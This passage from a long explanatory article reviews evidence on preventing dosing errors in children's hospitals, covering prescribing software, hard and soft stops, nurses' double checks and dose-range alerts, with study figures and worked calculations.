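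The improvement after a year is less certain than the early results. By then no wards were still using paper for comparison, so something other than the software might have reduced errors, though the researchers know of no other major safety measure at the hospital during that time. Even if the software caused the whole improvement, the rate of potentially harmful errors had only returned to about where it was on paper, and most of the reduction was in errors that posed little danger. The trial does not support anything near the 93% reduction in potential adverse drug events that reviewers in Kaushal's study had thought possible.

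Wrong doses were the most common error throughout, making up 46% of errors with paper prescribing and 51% a year after the change. Of the 21 children harmed during the trial, 15 had experienced a dose error. Similarly, in an earlier American study, computerised ordering reduced the serious errors that reached hospitalised children, according to AHRQ's patient safety website, PSNet. But it did not reduce injuries from drugs or dosing errors, which some of its features were meant to prevent.

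### Errors that the software makes possible

Prescribing software can introduce errors that aren't possible on paper, such as clicking on the wrong line of a menu. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) measured how often the software contributed to errors at the Sydney hospital over four years. They examined 1,315 prescribing errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. Two pharmacists studied the records, tried to reproduce the errors in a test version of the software, and judged 428 (about a third) to be technology-related. These included 17 of the 21 errors that could have killed a child.

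There were 1.5 technology-related errors per 100 orders at launch, 0.9 a year later and 1.1 after four years. After adjustment, the four-year rate was 20% below the launch rate, but the data were compatible with anything from a 41% fall to an 8% rise. Practice alone evidently did not remove these errors. New doctors arrive every year and use menus that make the same mistakes easy.

The errors arose in several ways:

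- **Selecting.** A prescriber picks the wrong order sentence from a drop-down menu, perhaps the line above or below the right one.
- **Editing.** A prescriber picks a ready-made order that is nearly right and changes only part of it. In one example, someone changed ondansetron, a drug against vomiting, from intravenous to oral but left in the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes. Felicity's doctor made the same kind of error.
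- **Working from an old view.** A prescriber orders a drug without refreshing the chart and so duplicates an order that a colleague has just made. Problems with new ways of working, of which this was the most common, caused more errors than any other mechanism in all three periods.
- **Using two systems.** Some prescriptions, such as certain pain infusions, stayed on paper, where the software could not take them into account.

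Five years after launch, the researchers entered all 428 faulty orders into the current software. Its safeguards, used as intended, should have prevented 140 of them. Hard stops would have prevented only ten of those, for example by refusing an order that still gave the dose in milligrams per kilogram instead of a total. The hospital could have built more hard stops, and it later changed some menus because of this research. But software can't easily block a valid order chosen by mistake, because another child may need that order.

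Potentially harmful errors unrelated to the software's design fell from 3.2 per 100 orders at launch to 1.5 after four years. Including technology-related errors, the four-year rate was 2.6, compared with 3.7 when the hospital used paper. These are raw rates without a control group, and the last sample dates from mid-2020, when the pandemic may have changed which children were in hospital. Still, the long-term benefit may be larger than the one-year results imply, and much of the remaining danger seems to come from the software's own design.

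### When a block stops a correct order

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial of software designed to stop prescribers from combining two drugs. The trial didn't test doses, but it is good evidence of what happens when software refuses an order. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The software refused the combination unless the prescriber certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both.

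Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders set off 342 alerts. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, prescribers gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% in the group with the usual intervention by a pharmacist. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from anyone was unethical. After six months the board stopped the trial because four patients in the group with the block had received one of the drugs late, though none came to harm.

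Part of the problem was that the trial counted every abandoned order as a success, although some patients need both drugs, including some people with HIV. In an editorial described in AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), David Bates, who also worked on Kaushal's study, called the trial a vivid illustration of the unintended consequences of computerised ordering.

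The cost of blocking correct orders depends on the same quantities as the value of an alarm: the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the proportion *p* of doses that are wrong. Let *h* be the average harm from a wrong dose that gets through, and *c* the average harm from delaying a correct one. The block does more good than harm if

*d* × *p* × *h* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *c*.

In the earlier illustration of 10,000 doses, a limit would stop 90 wrong doses and 495 correct ones, so it would be justified only if a wrong dose were at least 5.5 times as harmful as a delayed one. If only one order in 276 is wrong, which was the rate of potentially harmful dose errors in Kaushal's study, a wrong dose would have to be about 15 times as harmful. A tenfold overdose of morphine could well be that much worse than a late dose, but a slightly high dose of paracetamol would not be.

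If *f* is zero, this drawback disappears. No patient needs vincristine around the spinal cord, and no one needs to connect a feeding syringe to a vein, so those blocks can be absolute. Dose limits are harder to set because doctors sometimes exceed the usual range on purpose, as they did for very ill children on Felicity's ward. A limit loose enough to allow those doses will miss smaller errors, which is one reason hospitals often use warnings that staff can dismiss.

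Even requiring a weight can obstruct care. Staff can't always put a child who arrives unconscious on a scale, and if the software requires a number, someone may type in a guess. Stone recommends that staff in such cases use a tape that estimates weight from the child's length. People also find ways around blocks that slow them down. In its recommendations for 2026 and 2027, listed in Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*, ISMP tells hospitals to eliminate "proxy" scanning, in which staff scan a substitute for the barcode on the patient or the drug.

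### Combining safeguards

Each block covers only some of the points at which a dose can go wrong, so hospitals usually introduce several together. Koeck and colleagues reviewed 70 interventions against prescribing errors in children. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Interventions to reduce pediatric prescribing errors in professional healthcare settings* (2021), they concluded that bundles of interventions worked best and should combine changes to equipment or software with measures such as expert advice. This fits the Sydney results, where software with many safeguards still needed people who knew how to use it.

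The effect of each part of a bundle is less clear. Rinke and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of medication errors in children. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, those that compared computerised ordering with and without decision support, such as calculators and warnings, found 36% to 87% fewer prescribing errors with the support. That range is too wide for a hospital to predict its own result. The studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results, and only 1% of the studies came from community hospitals, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Interventions to reduce pediatric medication errors* (2014). Cochrane's *Interventions for reducing medication errors in children in hospital* included only seven studies. One of the clearer successes in that review was adding a clinical pharmacist, which puts another trained person on the ward but doesn't prevent anyone from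 entering a wrong dose.

For the 12 kg child, a kilogram-only scale would prevent a weight in pounds, a dose calculator would prevent a multiplication error, and stocking a single strength of liquid would prevent a mix-up of bottles. None of these would stop a nurse from misreading 7.5 mL as 75 mL. Giving 75 mL would be much harder if the ward kept no oral syringe larger than 10 mL, because the nurse would have to fill the syringe eight times.

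## The case for a second person's independent calculation

A second person who calculates the dose independently can catch any error that changes the answer, including errors that nobody foresaw, and so could not block, when designing the menus or choosing the syringes. The idea comes from engineering, where a duplicate part keeps a machine running if the first one fails. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that American hospitals began applying the idea to medicines in the 1960s, and that it spread around the world before anyone had tested whether it worked on a ward.

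Checks by a second person are now routine in children's care. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) read the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 64 (78%) required a second check of every medicine given to a child.

### Why two people should seldom make the same error

ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* (2019) is the best-known defence of the practice. Its main premise is that two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. David U's column *Double-Checking* (2003) reprints ISMP's arithmetic. If a pharmacy makes an error in 5% of prescriptions and a checker misses 5% of those errors, only 0.25% of prescriptions, or one in 400, leave the pharmacy with an error.

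This multiplication is valid only if the checker misses 5% of the errors that colleagues actually make. One of the 95% detection rates behind it came from errors that researchers planted in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Other studies in ISMP's table found much lower rates, such as 58% for errors during anaesthesia. If a second person caught only 58% of errors, an error rate of 5% would fall to 2.1%. That is still a useful reduction, but 2.1% is about eight times as high as 0.25%.

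The argument also depends on where an error comes from. ISMP calls an error endogenous if it arises in one person's mind, like a slip in division, which a colleague is unlikely to repeat. An exogenous error has an outside cause, such as a label with a hard-to-see decimal point, and that cause is still there when the second person looks. If the 12 kg child's record gives the weight as 26.5 kg, two nurses can calculate separately and get the same wrong dose. ISMP accepts that double checks are weaker against exogenous errors.

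For this reason, and because staff who must check everything don't have time to check properly, ISMP wants hospitals to use few double checks. It suggests reserving them for the most dangerous tasks, such as those involving opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy given into a vein. It does not recommend them for all children, or even for all high-alert drugs (those most likely to cause serious harm when staff make an error). Most of the English policies that Halligan and colleagues read go against this advice by requiring a second check for a vitamin as well as for morphine.

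ISMP also asks hospitals to decide what each check is meant to catch. Barcode scanning is more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug and the patient, but a second nurse may be the best protection against a wrongly programmed pump. In one of ISMP's examples, a prescriber, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all verify a cancer patient's body surface area, but no one verifies that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle. Checking the day even once could add much more protection than another calculation of the surface area, which would add almost none.

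### How to do the check, and how priming spoils it

ISMP would probably not spend a second nurse on a routine dose of oral paracetamol, but the dose makes a convenient example. For the 12 kg child, an independent double check would go roughly as follows:

1. The first nurse reads the order, the weight and the bottle, calculates 7.5 mL and draws it up, without telling the second nurse the result.
2. The second nurse goes back to the order and the child's record, finds the drug, the 15 mg per kilogram and the 12 kg, and considers whether they suit this child.
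3. The second nurse multiplies 15 by 12 to get 180 mg, reads the strength on the bottle, divides by 24 mg per mL and writes down 7.5 mL.
4. Only then does the second nurse read the volume in the syringe and compare it with the written figure.
5. If the two differ, both nurses go back to the order to find out why.

A primed double check omits the second and third steps. The first nurse holds up the syringe, says it contains 7.5 mL of paracetamol and asks a colleague to confirm it. The colleague now expects to see 7.5 mL and may see it even if the syringe holds something else, an effect called confirmation bias. One hospital safety officer surveyed by Halligan and colleagues contrasted asking a colleague to check "this morphine" with asking what the drug is, which makes the colleague read the label.

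Even when a second calculation is independent and correct, the person comparing the two figures can miss an error. *Double-Checking* describes a pharmacist who correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068 mL, but then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068 because he expected that number. Software that compared the two figures would have caught the tenfold error.

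Many staff don't regard independence as important. In a 2016 survey cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners considered it essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Of the 82 English hospital policies, 52 required the check to be independent, but only 21 explained how to do it or why independence matters. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and just 4% said practice always followed the policy.

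### The evidence up to 2019

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated three as good. Only seven compared errors with and without a double check; the other six measured how often nurses carried one out. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

In one of the good studies, researchers observed 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital. Nurses followed most steps of the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. A second person should be most useful at that step when the dose is based on weight. The researchers did not test whether the checks reduced errors.

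Another good study, from Finland, did find fewer errors with double checks. Observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses to adults, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when a second nurse had checked. But the checks were not assigned at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Two trials in working hospitals used random assignment, but both had trouble counting errors. On three Australian wards for older patients, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, but some kinds of error were counted only if staff chose to report them. In an American trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the other group. This probably made double checks look better than they were. Even so, the difference in errors between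 the groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

The third good study was a simulation. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated adult patient either a drug that needed a double check or one that didn't. Each case contained two planted errors:

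| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong weight-based dose | 9% | 33% |

Double checks clearly helped nurses find the wrong vial. Judging from the percentages, 12 of 22 pairs found it with a single check and all 21 did with a double check (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0005). Only two pairs found the wrong dose with a single check and seven with a double check. Chance could easily produce that difference, and two-thirds of the pairs still missed the error with a double check. Nurses can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but to find a wrong dose they have to redo the calculation, and many evidently did not.

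The design was also flawed because the double-check group gave insulin while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. Within the trial, nurses found both errors more often when they checked independently than when one primed the other. This supports ISMP's main point directly, but the evidence is thin. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had begun to suspect the error.

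Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors or harm. They added that only about 1% to 4% of errors in giving medicines injure anyone, so even a large reduction in errors might prevent little harm.

### ISMP's reply

ISMP answered a few weeks later in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that most of the studies were poor but drew a different conclusion from them. Few had separated independent checks from primed ones, and more than half had studied checks on every kind of drug, which ISMP had never recommended. If a hospital makes nurses work together to check every drug in a hurry and finds no benefit, it has learned little about a careful independent check of a heparin infusion. The 1% to 4% figure for harm is an average over all drugs, and the share must be higher for the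 few dangerous ones that ISMP has in mind.

These are fair points. ISMP also argues that all seven studies with a comparison found fewer errors with double checks, but this argument is weaker. In one study, of 12 rural American hospitals, nine of ten errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, against 16 of 23 when they checked alone. These numbers are tiny, but they don't favour double checks. In another, the difference was four reported errors in seven months against five. Several of the favourable studies also had flaws that would have produced such a result anyway, so counting the studies that agree adds little.

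ISMP was right that Koyama and colleagues had not shown that double checks are useless. But a hospital that spends hours of nursing time on them every day needs some evidence that they work, and in 2019 there was very little from children's wards.

### What nurses do on the ward

Such evidence was published in 2021, from the Sydney children's hospital where Westbrook and others had tested the prescribing software. Westbrook also co-wrote the 2019 review, which means much of the sceptical case comes from one research group. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Someone who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the children's records to find errors.

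Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and described in detail how to do one. Nurses carried out an independent check on 36 of them (1.0%). They did a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none on the other 231 (6.5%).

The checks made no measurable difference, with 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After adjustment for the nurses' experience, interruptions and other factors, the odds ratio was 0.89, and the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase. That range is wide partly because so few doses went without a check, and it leaves a modest benefit possible. The potential severity of the errors did not differ significantly. The study also counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, apart from wrong timing, and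 a second nurse who looks at a syringe can't catch all of those. But so many errors remained after a primed check that it clearly doesn't have the near-perfect detection rate used in ISMP's arithmetic.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. The researchers estimated the total for the whole hospital at 133 hours of nursing time a day, not counting the time spent looking for a colleague.

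The results were different when double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Wrong doses were also less common, at 17.3 per 100 against 29.0. Almost all of these checks were primed too, so priming can't fully explain why the compulsory checks failed. A nurse who asks for help because something seems doubtful probably gets a more attentive check than one who needs a second signature. Nurses may also have chosen to check doses that were already less likely to be wrong.

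An American children's intensive care unit went further and dropped its compulsory double checks of high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 37,968 doses, deaths, length of stay and reported errors did not change significantly. Westbrook cites this as evidence that hospitals can safely stop the checks. The result is reassuring about serious harm but is weak evidence about ordinary errors, because the unit counted only the errors that staff reported, and the Australian audit described earlier found that staff report very few.

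### A randomised trial of truly independent checks

This research could not settle whether independent checks work, because nurses so rarely do them. In 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomised trial that required nurses to check independently. In 41 simulated two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to prepare and give sets of medicines containing planted errors. Each pair used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. The sessions included 1,160 doses and 640 chances to detect an error. The last column of the table compares double with single checks after adjustment, with the range compatible with the data in brackets.

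| | Detected by single checks | Detected by independent double checks | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Pairs of nurses who checked independently missed about a third fewer errors than nurses checking alone. All of the gain came from the more experienced nurses. Early-career nurses did no better in pairs than alone, although they had outperformed the experienced nurses when working alone. This weakens the case for letting nurses choose when to double-check, because the least experienced nurses on the Sydney wards asked for optional checks most often.

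The most likely explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it. The researchers measured it by comparing the number of errors each nurse found when checking alone and when checking as the first of two nurses. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone. Knowing that a colleague would check again seems to have made them less thorough. Felicity's nurses had similarly relied on the pharmacy's approval.

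Pairs of nurses in the trial found more errors than nurses working alone. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone, but that figure describes each nurse's own performance.

Laboratory research suggests that loafing depends on how people share the work. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants who monitored an automated system together individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than those of one person working alone. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the loafing disappeared and the teams did better than individuals. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), one person and then another searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets. Neither loafed when the second person could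 not see the first one's marks, but the second spent much less time searching when the marks were visible. The teams still found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so a check by someone who has seen the first person's answer can be better than none.

In the nurses' trial, checking independently took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines. Whether that is worth the time depends on how often the doses are wrong. Suppose a second nurse raises detection by 11.4 percentage points, as in the trial, and takes 6.4 minutes per dose, as on the Sydney wards. If one dose in 20 contained a serious error, a hospital would catch one more serious error for every 175 checks, or about 19 hours of nursing time. If only one in 276 did, as in Kaushal's study, it would take about 2,400 checks and 260 hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they favor ISMP's advice to use the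 check sparingly over checking every dose or none.

These results may also be too favourable. Errors were far more common in the simulation than serious errors are on a ward, and Cymek notes that people tend to miss targets that seldom appear. The nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff don't follow double-checking rules.

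Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The ward study supports this better than the trial does, because compulsory checks had no measurable benefit on the ward, while independent checks had one in the trial. In England, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) describes a planned feasibility study of removing unnecessary double checks.

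### How much a second check can add

If two nurses' errors were unrelated, the pairs in the trial should have done much better than 77.7%. Suppose that each nurse misses a share *m* of errors. Let *A* be 1 if the first nurse misses a particular error and 0 if not, and let *B* be the same for the second nurse. *A* and *B* both have an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The probability that both nurses miss the error is the average of *A* × *B*, which equals *m*² plus the covariance of *A* and *B*. Their correlation *r* is that covariance divided by *m*(1 − *m*), so

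P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The pair misses a share *m*² of errors if the two nurses' misses are independent (*r* = 0), and a share *m* if they always miss the same errors (*r* = 1). In the latter case, the second check catches no additional errors.

Nurses checking alone in the trial missed 33.7% of errors, so *m* is 0.337. If the two checks were independent, a pair would miss 0.337², or 11.4%, but the pairs missed 22.3%. Solving 0.223 = 0.114 + *r* × 0.223 gives an *r* of about 0.49. (The second 0.223 is *m*(1 − *m*), which equals the pairs' miss rate by coincidence.) A second nurse would then miss about 66% of the errors that the first had missed, instead of the 34% expected under independence.

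This value of *r* is illustrative rather than measured. The calculation assumes that a pair catches every error that either nurse notices, and that nurses are as careful in pairs as they are alone. Loafing would violate the second assumption by raising *m*. If each nurse found 10% fewer errors when paired, *m* would be 0.403, and an *r* of 0.25 would explain the result. If loafing lowered each nurse's detection rate to 53%, it would explain the result without any correlation.

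Two people can also tend to miss the same errors even if they never communicate. Suppose that half the errors are so obvious that no nurse misses them, and that each nurse has a 67.4% chance of missing any of the others. Each nurse would miss 33.7% of all errors, as in the trial. Two nurses working separately would both miss 45% of the hard errors, and so 23% of all errors, which is almost exactly what the pairs missed. Keeping nurses apart removes the correlation caused by priming, but not the correlation caused by some errors being harder to see. A wrong weight in a child's record is an extreme example of a hard error.

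Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants use a similar formula for human failures. The chance of a second failure after a first is *k* + *a*(1 − *k*), where *k* is the normal chance of failure and *a* is the degree of dependence. Dividing the joint miss rate by *m* gives the same expression, with *m* in place of *k* and *r* in place of *a*. The standard handbook classes an *a* of 50% as "high dependence", so the illustrative 0.49 would be in that class. But *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that these levels have no documented technical basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. The paper's own estimates, from small numbers of students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100%. The students were carrying out successive steps in a procedure, not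 checking the same number, so these estimates don't show what *r* is for nurses. The formula applies to any two checkers, including a nurse and a language model, but someone has to measure *r* for each kind of pair.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each of two independent checkers questions 5% of correct doses, at least one of them will question 9.75%. Cymek found that teams whose members could not see each other's marks detected more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. On a ward, a false alarm usually takes a few minutes to resolve by repeating the calculation. That is minor compared with missing a tenfold overdose, but the total time grows with every dose that a hospital adds to the list.

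### Telling the checker what to look for

Lowering *m*, the share of errors that each person misses, also improves a second check. In a simulation of a Canadian chemotherapy clinic, ten nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps that a colleague had programmed. They used the clinic's existing checklist for half of the pumps and a redesigned one for the other half. Actors played the colleague and some of the patients, and interrupted the nurses as happens in a real clinic.

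The results depended mostly on how specific the checklist was. The old one had only a general instruction at the top to check the label against the patient's armband, and nurses using it found three of 20 cases in which the drug was for a different patient. The new one had a separate line for comparing the name and record number on the armband with the label, and nurses using it found 16 of 20. Both checklists listed the pump settings one by one, and nurses caught 80% to 90% of programming errors. When an item called for checking the label against the order without naming the details to compare, they found about half of the mismatches.

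The new checklist also told nurses to stop and ask whether the order made sense, with a picture to draw their attention. In some of the planted errors, the pump, label and order all agreed, but the order was wrong for the patient. Nurses found none of these errors with either checklist. In the terms used earlier, the list of specific comparisons helped nurses catch slips, but the general prompt to think did not help them catch mistakes. So for the 12 kg child, a line such as "multiply the milligrams per kilogram by today's weight and write down the answer" is likely to help nurses catch more errors than "is this dose appropriate?"

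To make the check more independent, the designers also arranged the items so that the second nurse would read the pump before seeing the order. This did not improve the detection of programming errors. The researchers concluded that confirmation bias had only moved to a later step, when the nurse compared the completed checklist with the order and saw what she expected, much as the pharmacist had with the interferon.

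## The case for warnings when a dose is out of range

A second nurse takes about six minutes to check each dose and often knows what answer to expect. Software can compare an order with stored limits almost instantly, and it does so the same way however busy the ward is. The case for these warnings is strongest for tenfold errors, since even a crude check should find most of them.

### How the check works

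When a prescriber enters an order, the software looks up a rule for that drug, the route and the child's age or weight. A full rule has several limits: the smallest and largest single dose, the largest total for a day, and the fewest and most doses a day. The software then divides the ordered dose *D* by the child's recorded weight *W*. If *L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits for a single dose in milligrams per kilogram, the order passes when

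*L* ≤ *D* / *W* ≤ *U*.

If the dose is outside the limits, a soft stop warns the prescriber, who can still place the order, often after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order.

Suppose the limits for oral paracetamol are 10 and 15 mg per kilogram. The 12 kg child's 180 mg is exactly 15 mg per kilogram, so it passes. An order for 1,800 mg comes to 150 mg per kilogram, ten times the upper limit, and sets off a warning. An order for 18 mg also sets off a warning, because it is below the lower limit. Felicity needed 100 units of dalteparin per kilogram, but her dose came to 987, which is above any sensible upper limit.

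A daily limit would also have caught the three-day-old baby's flucloxacillin overdose, which an upper limit on single doses would have missed.

The main error that a dose-range check misses is a wrong weight. Suppose a scale reads in pounds and someone records a 12 kg child as 26.5 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, a dose calculator gives about 398 mg. The dose-range check then divides 398 by the same 26.5, gets 15 mg per kilogram and accepts the order, although the child will actually receive 33 mg per kilogram. Tighter limits would not help, because dividing a dose by the weight used to calculate it always gives back the original amount per kilogram. A wrong weight can also make a correct dose look wrong. If the prescriber knew the child's true weight and ordered 180 mg, the software would calculate 6.8 mg per kilogram and warn of an underdose.

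AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a real case in which a 17-month-old's record listed a weight of 25 kg and the child was prescribed twice the correct dose. The mother noticed the wrong weight and called to report it. The commentary points out that the pharmacy would probably have received the same wrong weight, so a check there would have missed the error too.

To find such errors, software has to check the weight against something else, such as the child's age or last recorded weight. A weight of 26.5 kg is normal at about eight years old but not at two. Duke University Hospital added warnings about wrong or outdated weights to its prescribing software, as Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues (2011) describe in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*. The hospital's dosing rules also accounted for how premature a baby was, what the drug was for and how well the child's kidneys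 worked.

### Soft and hard stops in intensive care

The most encouraging study of these checks in children comes from Phoenix Children's Hospital in Arizona. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Creating an EHR Solution for Pediatric Dose Range Checking*, staff spent four months entering dose limits for 604 drugs, which covered 80% of the medicines doctors ordered. The system went live in February 2011, with a soft stop for some doses outside the limits and a hard stop for others. When a doctor overrode a warning, the software sent the reason to the pharmacist who reviewed the order.

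Balasuriya, Vyles and colleagues (2017), in *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, examined how prescribers in two of the hospital's intensive care units responded before and after the change. The old system, which had only soft stops, gave warnings on 0.3% of orders, and the new one gave warnings on 3.4%. The counts for hard stops in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

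| | Old system, soft stops | New system, soft stops | New system, hard stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 30 | 283 | 136 |
| Prescriber reduced the dose | 3 (10%) | 70 (25%) | 39 (29%) |
| Prescriber cancelled the order | 0 | 27 (10%) | 87 (64%) |
| Order went through unchanged | 27 (90%) | 186 (66%) | 10 (7%) |

For every 10,000 orders, the old system produced about 30 warnings, and prescribers changed or cancelled three orders in response. The new system produced about 340 warnings, and prescribers changed or cancelled about 180 orders. More than half of those 180 orders were changed or cancelled after hard stops, although hard stops were only a third of the warnings. Ten orders went through unchanged after a hard stop, so prescribers evidently had some way to bypass it.

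The comparison had no control group and included only 30 warnings under the old system. The fall in unchanged orders after a soft stop was still statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the rises in reduced doses (p = 0.07) and cancelled orders (p = 0.08) were not. The paper's full title claims that the system reduced prescribing errors, but the study measured what prescribers did after a warning, which is only indirect evidence of that. Some of the cancelled orders may have been correct, a problem that also arose in the University of Pennsylvania's trial of blocked drug combinations.

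More direct evidence comes from an American hospital that introduced dosing warnings for psychiatric drugs. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* reports that tenfold errors fell from 5% to 3%, and the share of prescriptions at the recommended daily dose rose from 19% to 29%. The same paper notes that other warnings have had no effect on prescribing or have made it worse. In Sydney, wrong doses remained the most common error even though the software had dose-range limits.

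### The accuracy of the limits

A dose-range check can be no better than its limits. Many hospitals buy theirs from a commercial supplier. Kirkendall (2012), in *Pediatric Drug-Dosing Rules*, tested one supplier's rules at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. He chose 30 medicines, including paracetamol drops, and looked up five limits for each medicine in each of five age groups, 750 rules in all. His reference standard was the most common recommendation among five respected dosing guides. Of the supplier's rules, 413 (55.1%) matched it.

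The 45% figure is not the share of warnings that were wrong, because Kirkendall counted a rule as a match only if it agreed exactly with the standard. A limit that was slightly too high counted as a mismatch, as did one that was ten times too high. He also deliberately included the medicines that produced the most warnings and those whose warnings doctors most often overrode. The match rate was 66.3% for commonly prescribed medicines and 46.5% for those with the highest override rates. Some of the matches, however, were cases in which neither the supplier nor the guides had a rule, which gives the child no protection.

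The supplier's rules would both miss errors and cause false alarms, so a hospital could not fix them by simply raising or lowering all the limits. Averaged over every day of childhood, 15.2% of the rules were too loose and would let some wrong doses through, 14.1% were too strict and would flag correct doses, and 6.9% were missing although the guides had a recommendation. The limits on single doses, which are the most useful against tenfold errors, matched the guides less than half the time.

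Kirkendall suggests that suppliers may keep to approved doses for fear of being sued. Doctors often have to prescribe outside those approvals for children, because many drug labels have too little information about use in children. Even specialists do not fully agree on what counts as a wrong dose. In *A modified Delphi to define drug dosing errors in pediatric critical care*, a panel of experts settled on defining an error for most drugs as a dose more than 10% above or below the reference range, with a smaller margin for very toxic drugs and a larger one for safer drugs. With a 10% margin, the 12 kg child's upper limit would be 198 mg instead of 180 mg.

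Two studies at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio measured how such limits perform in use. Both examined the 47,181 orders that its doctors wrote for inpatients in one month of 2011. Stultz, Porter and Nahata (2014), in *Sensitivity and specificity of dosing alerts for dosing errors*, found 257 dosing errors among them. Their percentages give these approximate counts:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
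|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 155 | 102 | 257 |
| Other orders | 1,780 | 45,144 | 46,924 |
| Total | 1,935 | 45,246 | 47,181 |

The detection rate was 60.3% and the false-alarm rate 3.8%. Because wrong doses were rare, only 8.0% of the orders with warnings were wrong. The most common reason for a missed error was that the limits did not depend on the illness. If a drug is given at 10 mg per kilogram for one infection and 40 for another, a check that uses the same limits for both must accept both doses, so it will miss a fourfold overdose in a child with the first infection.

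Prescribers had overridden a warning on all 155 flagged errors, and 41% of those doses, about 63, reached the child. The pharmacy may have caught many of the rest, but how much the warnings contributed to stopping them is unclear from the study's summary.

Stultz and Nahata (2014), in *Appropriateness of commercially available and partially customized medication dosing alerts*, examined the 1,935 orders with warnings and judged 86.2% of the warnings inappropriate. In 28.2% of cases the dose was within the range in a widely used children's reference, and in 58.0% it was outside the range but justifiable for that patient. They counted the 5.8% of warnings for drugs with no dosing recommendation as appropriate.

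These results probably somewhat understate the system's benefit. All 1,935 orders had an overridden warning, which suggests that the sample left out orders that prescribers corrected or abandoned when warned. Those orders would include the warnings' clearest successes. Even so, doctors at this hospital who went ahead with an order after a warning were usually right to do so.

### Alert fatigue and reasonable dismissal

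A high override rate can result from incorrect warnings, although hospitals often treat it as a sign of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing too many of them. If 8% of the warnings at Nationwide were correct, a perfectly attentive doctor would have overridden 92%, while a tired doctor who dismissed every warning would have overridden 100%. Their override rates would be similar, even though the tired doctor would have missed every error.

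Someone has to review each override to judge whether it was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. Doctors overrode between 82% and 96.8% of dose warnings, and researchers who checked the patients' records judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. One acceptable reason was that the patient had tolerated the dose before.

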